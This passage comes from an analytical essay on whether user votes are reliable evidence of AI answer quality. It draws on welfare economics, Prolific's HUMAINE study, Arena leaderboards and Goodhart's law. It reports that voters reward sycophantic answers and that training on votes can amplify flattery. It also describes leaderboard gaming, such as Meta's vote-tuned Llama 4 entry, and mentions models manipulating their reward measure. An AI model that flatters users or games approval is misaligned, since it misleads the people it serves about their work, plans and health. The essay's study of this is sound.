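1. Discard a choice only if there is clear evidence that the person misunderstood the options and would otherwise have chosen differently.
2. Among the remaining choices, count one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

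If a customer takes chocolate or a banana depending on which is at eye level, the method ranks neither above the other. Similarly, it would draw no ranking from the founder's evening and morning votes. It would count the vote of a founder who knew about the $20 loss and voted for the praise. It would discard the vote of a founder who mistook the praise for an assessment, if they would have voted differently had they understood. This is difficult to apply in practice because a log of votes doesn't record what anyone believed when they voted.

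Sugden replies that desires are no firmer a foundation than preferences, because what matters to a person may change from moment to moment, just as their choice of snack does. He also objects to how economists have identified misunderstandings. In one experiment, people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they saw its final payout or its rate of return. The researchers treated the answers based on the payout as correct for anyone who misunderstood compound interest. Sugden compares the two descriptions to two languages, neither more correct than the other, and calls it elitism to dismiss people's choices because they don't know the mathematics of rational choice theory. Thoma concedes that her approach allows paternalism about means, and asks why, if we defer to people's mistaken views about what is good for them, we shouldn't also defer to their mistaken views about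 how to get it.

The disagreement makes little difference for most votes on chatbots, because neither side gives a developer grounds to overrule a settled taste for warmth. The hard case is the founder who came away believing that the company makes money on each customer. Sugden's own example of the electricity tariffs seems to favor Thoma here, since $40 of income is less than $60 of advertising however anyone describes it. But a defender of user preference who admits such exceptions needs a rule for recognizing them, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson try to supply one.

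### The HUMAINE study

These arguments are reasons to defer to users, but they aren't evidence of what users reward. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from HUMAINE, a continuing study by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports results up to June 2026, covering 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models by 23,707 people in the UK and US.

Each participant chooses a topic and sends each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, the participant compares the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety, then picks an overall winner or declares a tie. Petrova and colleagues, who work at Prolific, report that a typical session took about 15 minutes and that participants earned £9 an hour. They recruited people across age groups, ethnicities and political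 affiliations and weighted the results to match census figures, whereas Arena counts the votes of whoever visits its website.

To find out why answers won these votes, Prolific had language models score the conversations for other features, including how well each answer achieved the user's goal (which Prolific calls substance), how sycophantic it was, and how long it was. It then counted two kinds of clear-cut result. In a "taste win", the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering. In a "cheap win", a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1.

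That ratio supports trusting users, but it describes a minority of votes. Prolific puts the gap between the two kinds of win at about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 and about 6 in 2026. At a ratio of 2.49 to 1, those gaps mean that the two kinds together make up less than a quarter of the votes. In many of the others, it is impossible to tell which feature decided the vote, for example because the more effective answer was also the more flattering one.

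Prolific therefore also estimated the effect of each feature across 49,383 votes and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so an answer that wins three times out of four has odds of 3. An odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies those odds. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it lowers the odds. Prolific's ratios are for a lead of one standard deviation in a feature, which is roughly a typical difference between two answers.

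| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, allowing for model strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. For example, if the odds are even (1), a typical lead in sycophancy raises them to 1.12, which is a probability of 1.12/(1 + 1.12), or about 53%.

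The pooled figures mix two effects. A sycophantic answer may win because voters like sycophancy, or because the model that wrote it is popular for other reasons. Adjusting for each model's overall strength removes the second effect, along with about 60% of the apparent reward for sycophancy. Prolific calls the result the within-model figure. It attributes the excess to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, which is puzzling, because if sycophantic models were weaker, ignoring their weakness should make sycophancy look less rewarding than it is. The remaining effect is small but real, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.15. People reward agreement almost regardless of the answer's substance.

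Other results fit the claim that users know their own situation. Answers that addressed the user's particular circumstances did better (odds ratio 1.21), and most of this advantage remained after Prolific controlled for substance. Participants could also separate the qualities they were judging. In about 17% of votes, they chose an overall winner that they had marked as worse in at least one respect, which Prolific interprets as a conscious trade-off. They seem to have slightly regretted the trade-off, or at least valued the result less, because they rated their likelihood of using the winner again at an average of 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 when one model was better in every respect.

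Other results give less reason to trust users' preferences. Answers that expressed an appropriate amount of doubt did slightly worse than overconfident ones (0.91). In the earlier round of 28 models, participants declared a tie on trust and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10% of the time. Either the models hardly differed in trustworthiness or people couldn't judge it from a short chat.

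Prolific also tried to predict each vote from the conversation and never got much above 66%. A defender of user preference might say the rest reflects what only the user knows, such as whether the advice fits their budget. The rest may also be noise, since the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their choice between closely matched options when they judged the same pairs again. Prolific says only a repeat test of its own participants could tell the two explanations apart, and it hasn't run one.

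The study's main weakness is that language models scored the features. If the founder's goal was to feel encouraged, a scorer could count the praise as substance. Scores for substance and sycophancy were nearly uncorrelated (0.04), so this can't have happened often, but a scorer might also miss flattery like its own. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells human evaluation to AI developers, and that service is worth more if its raters have good judgment. But it also published the less convenient finding that people rewarded sycophancy.

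A single conversation also can't show what happens afterward. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports experiments in which people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair it. A vote at the end of the chat would have recorded only that they liked the answer.

### Why flattery can distort training without moving a ranking

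Prolific next rebuilt its ranking to remove the advantage that models gain from sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. The new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the ordinary one. Among 51 models, that correlation allows a typical shift of about two places, though a few models moved further. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. Still, flattery would rarely have led someone using the ordinary ranking to choose a much worse model.

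A ranking of models by user preference records only the differences between them, so it can't show whether they have all become more flattering. Suppose three models score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 on the logarithmic scale that leaderboards use. Each developer then makes its model more flattering, which raises the scores by 0.3 to 2.3, 1.8 and 1.3. The gaps stay the same, so the order and the predicted win rates don't change, even though every user now gets more flattery.

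Training depends on how answers differ, and answers are often alike in substance. Two replies to the founder might both point out the $20 loss, with one adding an opening compliment. If voters slightly favor the compliment, a reward model learns to score it slightly higher, and training makes compliments more common. The same small effect recurs for every prompt where flattery is possible. Prolific adds that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn an exaggerated preference for sycophancy. On the logarithmic scale, the pooled odds ratio of 1.33 is about 0.29 and the within-model ratio of 1.12 is about 0.11, so the reward model would overestimate sycophancy's real appeal by more than a factor of two.

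So far, the models in HUMAINE show no such drift. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones (the correlation was about 0.01), and Prolific says that one company's flagship went from among the most sycophantic to roughly neutral in a single generation. But the share of contests decided by surface appeal has risen from 6.6% toward 9%. Prolific attributes this to models becoming closer in substance, so that flattery decides more of the votes. If that is right, votes would become a worse guide to quality as models improve, even if users' judgment stayed the same.

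### Public leaderboards in 2026

Arena, called LMArena until January 2026, is the best-known public test of whether votes can be trusted. In June, it reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and annualized revenue of $100 million. It sells evaluations to some of the laboratories whose models it ranks. Its competitors include Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, which also ranks models by human votes.

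The top scores on Arena are now very close. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's standings, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late November with 1527 points and Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1501. On Arena's scale, a 26-point gap means the first model would win about 54% of decisive votes against the tenth. The leader's score had a margin of error of ±10 points. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes could change which model came first. Votes are therefore weak evidence for choosing among the top few models. They are much better at separating models 200 points apart, where the stronger one would win about 76% of the time.

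Developers have tried other ways to win votes without improving their models. In early 2025, according to The Decoder, Meta privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. It then entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized to appeal to voters. The ordinary version did much worse. LMArena tightened its policies and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customization clearer.

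Private testing can inflate a score through luck alone. If a developer tests 50 equally good versions of a model, some will score higher than they deserve, and the developer can publish the one with the highest score. Outside researchers argued that this could add 100 points or more. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this figure came from a simulation with arbitrary settings, and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The gain shrinks toward zero as new visitors vote. LMArena also pointed out that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and promised to mark scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

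This is a good answer to the problem of luck, because new votes can expose a version that was merely lucky. LMArena also said that any sizable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", which is harder to accept. A version that is better only at pleasing voters will please the new voters too. Meta's customized Maverick was an improvement only if "better" means "preferred", which is the circular definition again.

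Surge AI, which competes with Arena to sell human data to AI developers, makes the harshest criticism. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the voter chose an answer stating that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Surge blames voters who skim for two seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis. The cake pan answer is clearly wrong, but the 52% figure is less informative because Surge doesn't say how many disagreements were about facts rather than taste. HUMAINE participants, who had to hold a conversation before voting, didn't reward length at all, so the way Arena collects votes may be partly to blame.

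Arena has responded by correcting for style. It estimates how much features such as length and formatting usually help an answer win, and subtracts that advantage from each model's score. When Arena introduced the correction in 2024, small models such as GPT-4o-mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, and the customized Maverick dropped once Arena corrected for this. The method can overcorrect. If better answers tend to be more cheerful, correcting for cheerfulness also removes some of the credit for quality, and Arena acknowledges that its data can't rule this out.

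In July 2026, Arena added an automated fact check because checking facts is slow and voters may not do it. Search agents look up the individual claims in a sample of answers and estimate how likely each is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins a second contest, on accuracy, which counts for 25% of a combined score. Users have to switch this ranking on. After examining more than 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive relationship between a model's popularity and its accuracy, and most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more.

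Arena still defends its voters by arguing that a model that refuses every question never says anything false, and only votes show that it is useless. Arena also considers clear and attractive writing part of a good answer, so it sees nothing wrong with rewarding it, provided that it doesn't hide errors. The weak link between popularity and accuracy is also compatible with HUMAINE's correlation of 0.99, because Prolific removed the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence from people's votes, which doesn't correct for false statements that voters failed to notice.

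## The case for trusting preference only under certain conditions

Someone who misses a false statement about tax law may still know whether an email sounds too stiff. People who hold the conditional view therefore trust a user's approval on some tasks and not on others. They need a way to tell these tasks apart that doesn't depend on already knowing whether the user is right.

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, discuss a similar problem in cost-benefit analysis, where economists measure how much a policy benefits people by what they will pay for it. They deny that people are better off simply because they got what they preferred, since people sometimes want things for someone else's sake, and false beliefs can lead them to want what is worse for them. But preferences can still be good evidence of what benefits people. Hausman and McPherson think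 this evidence is reliable when people are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. By this standard, an answer's quality is how much it benefits the user, whatever benefit turns out to consist in.

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the view, in the form Hausman later gave it, as three conditions:

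1. The person has true beliefs about the available options.
2. The person is a competent judge of what is good for them.
3. The person is choosing for their own benefit.

Hersch illustrates these conditions with a drink that contains arsenic. Someone might drink it because they don't know what arsenic is, or because they are in despair and wrongly think that death would be good for them. Someone else might drink it to convince the authorities that a city's water is poisoned. None of these choices is evidence that the drink is good for the person who drinks it.

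The founder of the meal-kit company could fail any of the three conditions in less dramatic ways. They fail the first if they thought the praise meant the figures worked. They fail the second if they know about the $20 loss on each customer but think growth will fix it, since more customers would increase the total loss. They fail the third if they chose the praise to cheer up a worried business partner. Paid raters fail the third condition by design, because they choose on behalf of whoever wrote the prompt. A developer who relies on them needs a separate reason to think they are good judges of other people's interests.

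### Whether informed users are reliable

Even when users meet all three conditions, someone still has to show that their preferences are reliable. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson haven't shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence of well-being in some other sense.

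To show that votes on an AI assistant's answers are reliable enough, a researcher would need tasks on which the benefit to users can be measured without asking them. The researcher would select users who meet the three conditions before recording their votes, then count how often they chose the answer that helped them more. If the researcher called users competent only after they had picked the better answer, their record would be perfect by definition and wouldn't show that votes are reliable. To show that votes are the best evidence, the researcher would also have to compare them with other kinds of evidence on the same tasks. If votes picked the more helpful answer 75% of the time and expert reviewers picked it 85% of the time, votes might be good enough to use but wouldn't be the best evidence.

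The researcher also needs some idea of what counts as a benefit. Hausman argues that people can rely on platitudes, such as that illness makes a life worse and enjoyment makes it better, without settling the philosophy of well-being. Losing one's savings is bad for a person on almost any theory, so a researcher could check the founder's vote against what happened to the founder's savings. Hersch considers the objection that if we already know from platitudes what is good for people, we don't need to consult their choices. He suggests that policymakers can use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms. Similarly, a developer that has checked votes on dinner recipes against results and found them reliable could trust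 votes on cocktail recipes, which it hasn't checked.

Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures of well-being just as well, including life-satisfaction surveys and figures on health or literacy. When these measures conflict with people's choices, the evidential view gives no reason to favor the choices. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, adds that platitudes are little help in the many cases where theories of well-being conflict. Suppose an amateur poet spends happy evenings writing because an assistant overpraises the poems. The praise is probably good for the poet if well-being consists of pleasant experiences, but it may be bad for them if well-being also includes knowing the truth about one's work. Fumagalli also notes Hausman's admission that the conditions of the evidential view "are often not met".

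These objections limit what votes can establish, but they don't apply to many everyday tasks. For example, judging whether a user is better off with a working spreadsheet formula doesn't require a theory of well-being.

### Choices that rest on a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid the question of what benefit is by defining it through choice. Their relation x P* y, the ranking rule that Thoma defends, holds when a person never chooses y if x is available, whatever the time of day, the default option or the order of the options on a screen. Bernheim and Rangel call such circumstances "ancillary conditions" and suggest separating them from the options themselves by asking what would stay the same if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A car's color would stay the same, for example, but the hour at which its owner would have picked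 it would no longer matter.

Let x be the critical answer to the founder and y the flattering one. If the founder picks x every time both are available, at any hour and in either position on the screen, then x P* y, and if the founder always picks y instead, then y P* x. A developer can't dismiss the compliments as an ancillary condition, because they are part of the answer no matter who chooses it.

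The relation ranks neither answer above the other if the founder's choice varies. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their choice when they judged the same pairs again, so the relation would leave many comparisons unresolved. Bernheim thinks economists should accept such gaps. If a person values an object at anything from $3 to $5 depending on the circumstances, Bernheim reports the range instead of looking for a true value inside it. A developer could similarly report that a model wins 40% of votes in the evening and 60% in the morning, instead of averaging them to 50% and calling it a tie.

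A bigger problem is that a person may always choose the flattering answer because they always misread it. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", but that requires a test for confusion. In 2016 Bernheim proposed one that distinguishes direct judgments, which are about things people want for their own sake, from indirect judgments about how to get them. In his example, Norma chooses a yellow box because she remembers it containing bananas, but it contains pears. Her liking for bananas is a direct judgment, which no one has grounds to correct, while her choice of box is an indirect judgment based on a false memory.

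Most votes on an assistant's answers are indirect judgments, because users usually want the text as a means to something else, such as a company that survives or a pleasant evening. A vote on a bedtime story is closer to a direct judgment, because the user wants the story itself.

Bernheim also points out that economists often define mistakes circularly. They call a choice mistaken if it conflicts with a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that weren't mistaken. He avoids this by testing whether the person misunderstood the options and would otherwise have chosen differently, as in the first step of the method Thoma defends. He counts a misunderstanding only if it conflicts with the information available to the person.

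Norma's misunderstanding counts because she has looked inside the boxes before. But the red box contains apples, so her choice is a mistake only if she prefers apples to pears.

A developer could apply this test by asking the founder a factual question before the vote, such as how much the company would gain or lose by signing up 1,000 customers. A founder who expects a profit has misunderstood the plan. The developer could then show them that the company would lose $20,000, let them vote again, and discount the original vote only if they switch to the critical answer.

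Regret alone would not be enough to show that a choice was mistaken. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may only have changed her mind, but if she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified a mistake. Similarly, a founder who says "I thought it had checked my figures" tells us more than one who says "I wish I'd listened to the other answer".

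Bernheim and two colleagues ran an investment experiment, which Sugden objects to, that combines a factual test with a comparison between two descriptions of the same offer. An investor might read that $10 will grow by 6% a day for 15 days, or that the investment will pay $24 after 15 days. Someone who forgets that interest compounds would expect only $19 from the first description. Suppose an investor would pay up to $12 after reading the first description and up to $15 after reading the second. The $3 gap doesn't show which valuation is wrong. Bernheim would discard the $12 only if the investor also failed a test on compound interest. A developer could similarly give the founder the same criticism in two forms, one saying that advertising costs exceed revenue by half and the other stating the loss on 1,000 customers. If the founder's vote depended on the wording and they couldn't calculate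 the loss themselves, their vote on the version that stated the loss would deserve more weight.

Bernheim's test misses errors that the user had no way to detect. It compares a person's understanding with the information available to them, and a user often has only the information the assistant provides. The founder supplied the $60 and $40 figures and could have noticed the problem. A patient who believes an assistant's confident but false claim about a drug may have had no way to tell it was false, in which case the patient's choice isn't a mistake by Bernheim's definition. The evidential view handles this case better because it requires the user's beliefs to be true.

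### Ratings, choices and stated priorities

Bernheim gives choices priority over reports of happiness or satisfaction. In pilot surveys, he and a colleague found that very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, though such scores were common for past happiness. Satisfaction surveys for chatbots may have a similar bias. But votes between two answers aren't clearly better, because they resemble hypothetical choices. Bernheim warns that these can differ systematically from real ones.

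*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares two AI systems at matching people's decisions, one using each person's past choices and the other using a written description of their preferences. The system that used past choices matched people about three percentage points more often. It did better for 46% of people and worse for 28%. Choices therefore contain information that people leave out of their descriptions. But the experiment counted a decision as correct if the person would have made it, so the result can't show that either system chose well.

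People also reward features they may not have thought about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven attributes. A longer answer may be more complete, so this doesn't prove that people rated badly, but a developer can't assume that a high rating was for the qualities the user had said were important.

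### How much a win should count

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much a user test should change a developer's mind. In its odds form, it is:

odds that the model is better after a win = odds before × (chance of a win if it is better / chance of a win if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, a win is no evidence at all.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model is as likely as not to serve users better than the old one. If it is better, it has an 80% chance of winning a user test. If it is only more flattering, it has a 70% chance. After a win, the probability that it is better is:

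(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53

The win has raised the developer's confidence by only three percentage points. Now suppose the developer makes both models equally flattering before the test, and that a worse model would then win only 20% of the time. The same win gives:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

The better model has an 80% chance of winning in both tests. The likelihood ratio rises from about 1.14 to 4 because a worse model is less likely to win in the second test.

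Collecting more votes doesn't fix the first test, because a flattering model that people really prefer will keep winning. Even if each repetition were independent, the developer would need 11 wins in a row to learn as much as they would from one win with flattery held fixed.

The developer also has to estimate how likely a model that isn't better is to be more flattering. If only half of the models that aren't better are more flattering, and the rest would win 20% of the time, a model that isn't better has a 45% chance of winning. A win then raises the probability that the new model is better to 0.80/1.25, or 0.64. The team that tested the GPT-4o update in April 2025 needed an estimate of this kind, since users could have liked the update for being better or for being more sycophantic.

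Controlling for flattery is difficult. Arena and Prolific subtract its estimated effect after the vote, which risks overcorrecting. A developer could rewrite both answers in the same tone before showing them, but this might soften a necessary criticism. The 20% figure also assumes that users can recognize the worse answer once neither answer flatters them. If they can't judge the relevant quality at all, a better model and a worse one may each win half the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, however carefully the developer controls for tone.

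### Answers that users can't judge even afterward

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them credence goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain that the term extended an earlier classification of ordinary, search and experience goods. Tasks for an AI assistant fit these categories fairly well.

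| Type of good | When the buyer can judge it | Everyday example | Similar task for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Already knows what it is like | Petrol | Putting a list in alphabetical order |
| Search | On inspection, before buying | Clothes | Making an email less stiff |
| Experience | After using it | Wine | Suggesting a recipe |
| Credence | Often not even after using it | Car repair | Advising whether a symptom needs treatment |

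A car owner can tell that the car runs but often can't tell whether it needed all the work on the bill. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that this doubt remains after the customer has paid. Return visits don't do much to settle it, since a customer may happily go back to a mechanic whose repairs always work but are often unnecessary. Similarly, a user who follows an assistant's advice to take a supplement for a cold will probably recover, and may credit the supplement.

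*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) makes a related distinction between training a chatbot to give medical answers that users like and finding the treatment that most benefits a patient. In the paper's example, a patient is choosing between statins and changes to diet and exercise. The chances that each will work don't depend on how the chatbot phrases its answer or on how many users like it. The patient's preferences still matter, because one patient may dislike taking pills more than another. Approval can therefore be evidence of which risks and burdens the patient is willing to accept, even though it is poor evidence of the medical facts.

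A test can sometimes reveal a quality that users couldn't judge for themselves. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues did this for teaching in a 2019 study of a physics course at Harvard. After 11 weeks of ordinary classes, half the students attended a polished lecture while the other half covered the same material through active learning, in which students work on problems themselves. The groups swapped for a later class. After each class, students reported how much they felt they had learned and took a test on the material. They scored higher after active learning but felt that they had learned less. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated".

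A department that chose between the two methods by student vote would therefore have picked the worse one. The researchers suggest that students mistook the extra mental effort for a sign of poor learning. For the same reason, users might overrate an assistant that explains everything smoothly. In TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, two of the researchers advise teachers to tell students that the struggle is a sign of deep learning. The Harvard Gazette also reports that overall evaluations rose in the Harvard courses that switched to active learning, so students' opinions may improve once they see results. But the gap can last longer than one class. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared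 with 77% in courses with little.

Other students have judged the methods more accurately, at least on average. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students. Interactive sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56. These students had experienced team-based learning in their first year, which may have helped them judge the methods.

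Their individual judgments were less accurate. Nearly all the improvement in test scores came from the half of the class with weaker grades. The stronger half's ratings of how much they had learned rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but their scores rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05. A survey of the whole class would have favored the better method, even though many of the students misjudged how much it had helped them.

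### When people stay longer than they want to

A person can also know what is good for them and not do it. Hersch gives the example of a smoker who understands the risks but lacks the willpower to quit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

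Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the latest item, such as a post or video. The other is reflective and thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere.
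- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive side continue automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs the user W. If the user visits at all, the expected results are therefore:

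utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as a platform makes its content more moreish but no better.

| p | Session length (items) | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |

A platform that looks only at session length would choose the fourth row, where engagement has doubled and the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement always peaks at the level where the user's utility reaches zero, and anything beyond that level makes the user quit entirely. This result holds even though they assume that the platform wants to benefit its users and has no interest in profit.

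Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.9, the session is again 10 items long, but the user's utility is 10. The platform can't distinguish this from the fourth row by session length alone. Moreishness isn't always harmful either, since engaging content may also be more enjoyable. If v = 2 + 0.8p, utility climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where the session lasts nearly 14 items.

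Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about social media, but a chatbot exchange could play the same role as a post. If the assistant ends every answer by offering to do one more thing, the founder might get five useful replies about the plan and then spend five more choosing names for the meals.

In the model, the user's reflective side decides whether to visit. A return visit therefore shows that the user expects some benefit, which supports OpenAI's decision to play down time spent and look at whether people come back. But a return visit doesn't distinguish a utility of 5 from a utility of 1. The model also assumes that users can estimate their own benefit accurately, whereas a founder would happily come back while still believing the praise.

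Bernheim challenges the decision to count only the reflective side's preferences. He points out that one could just as well say that happiness lies in living in the moment and that people overthink their plans. He wonders whether economists who always side with the long-term self are "successful workaholics" who want everyone to be like them. He accepts that addiction justifies overruling some choices, because there is evidence that addictive drugs disrupt how the brain predicts rewards, but he wouldn't extend this to every case in which people change their minds. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot past midnight, having planned to stop at ten, may be giving in to an impulse or may have found the conversation better than expected, so the length of the conversation doesn't show that it was good for the user. Bernheim and Rangel's relation wouldn't rank either stopping or continuing above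 the other.

To retrain a system that follows their impulses, users may have to turn down things they would enjoy. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants calm music while working but listens for longer whenever a favorite artist comes on. Suppose the user stays for an average of 10 songs by the artist and 4 calm songs. A platform that maximizes listening time will switch to calm music only if the user accepts the artist less than 40% as often as the calm music. The user's clicks then partly reflect a strategy for influencing later recommendations, and a developer who treats each click as a simple preference will misread them.

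### Conditions for trusting revealed preference

These arguments suggest six conditions under which users' choices are good evidence of what serves them, provided the model hasn't changed what they want. Which conditions matter most depends on the task.

1. For editing, formatting and naming things, users must be able to see the relevant quality in the answer itself. They usually can, so an immediate vote is good evidence.
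2. For recipes, travel directions and simple software fixes, users must have tried the answer and be able to tell whether it caused the result. A choice made after dinner is better evidence than one made after reading the recipe.
3. For business plans, contracts and investments, users must understand what they are choosing. A developer can ask them a factual question and discount the votes of those who would choose differently once they knew the answer.
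4. For hobbies and personal schedules, users must be choosing for their own benefit. The condition often fails when a parent asks about a child's illness or a contractor rates answers to someone else's question.
5. For feedback on essays, poems and plans, the answers must be equally flattering. Otherwise, a win may show only which one gave more praise.
6. For entertainment and companionship, users must have some distance from the temptation to continue. A time limit they set in advance, or a return after a break, is better evidence than a long session.

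Medical, legal and financial advice often fails the first two conditions, because users can't see whether the advice is right and may never find out. Their choices can still show whether an explanation was clear and which risks they would accept, but someone else has to check whether the advice was correct.

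## The case against trusting a preference signal that models are trained on

All six conditions concern the user and the task. Some critics object that the conditions ignore whether the developer has already trained the model on users' approval. Training an assistant on votes favors the kinds of answers that won votes before, so further votes for its answers are weaker evidence of quality.

Suppose an answer's approval score is the sum of its quality and its flattery, both measured in points. Across an assistant's ordinary answers, the two vary independently and by similar amounts. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than usual and 2 points more flattering, so the scores alone provide some information about quality. Suppose the developer then trains the assistant until its typical answer scores 4 points more than before. If flattery is easier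 to produce than quality, most of that gain may come from flattery, and a higher score no longer indicates the same improvement in quality.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Following earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, it lists at least four ways this can happen.

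In regressional Goodhart, the mildest kind, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get a decent team, but not the best one. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Extremal Goodhart occurs when training pushes answers outside the range in which the correlation held. Good answers might open with a friendly line, for instance, but an answer that is only friendly is useless. In adversarial Goodhart, the model manipulates the measure. The paper left this out because its models weren't capable enough, but warned that later models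 might be.

The damage from training depends on the kind of error in the measure. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the law has only a weak effect if the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the effect can be strong, in which case a higher score goes with lower quality among the top-scoring answers. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may not help. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes an earlier proof that, when rewards have such extremes, there is always some model with a very high score, a small penalty and low true quality.

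*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a pattern in which training on a flawed measure improves behavior up to some threshold and then makes it worse. A developer who trains on votes can't detect that threshold from the reward model's score, because the score keeps rising after behavior starts to get worse. New votes on the trained model's answers can show that the reward model predicted votes badly, but not that votes are a poor guide to quality.

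### Agreement in early preference data

Training can amplify a preference for agreement only if the votes contain one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from comparison data that Anthropic had published. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as friendliness, truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs, then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice.

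These features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the researchers had set aside for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so the effect of training on these votes depends on which quality voters favor when the two conflict.

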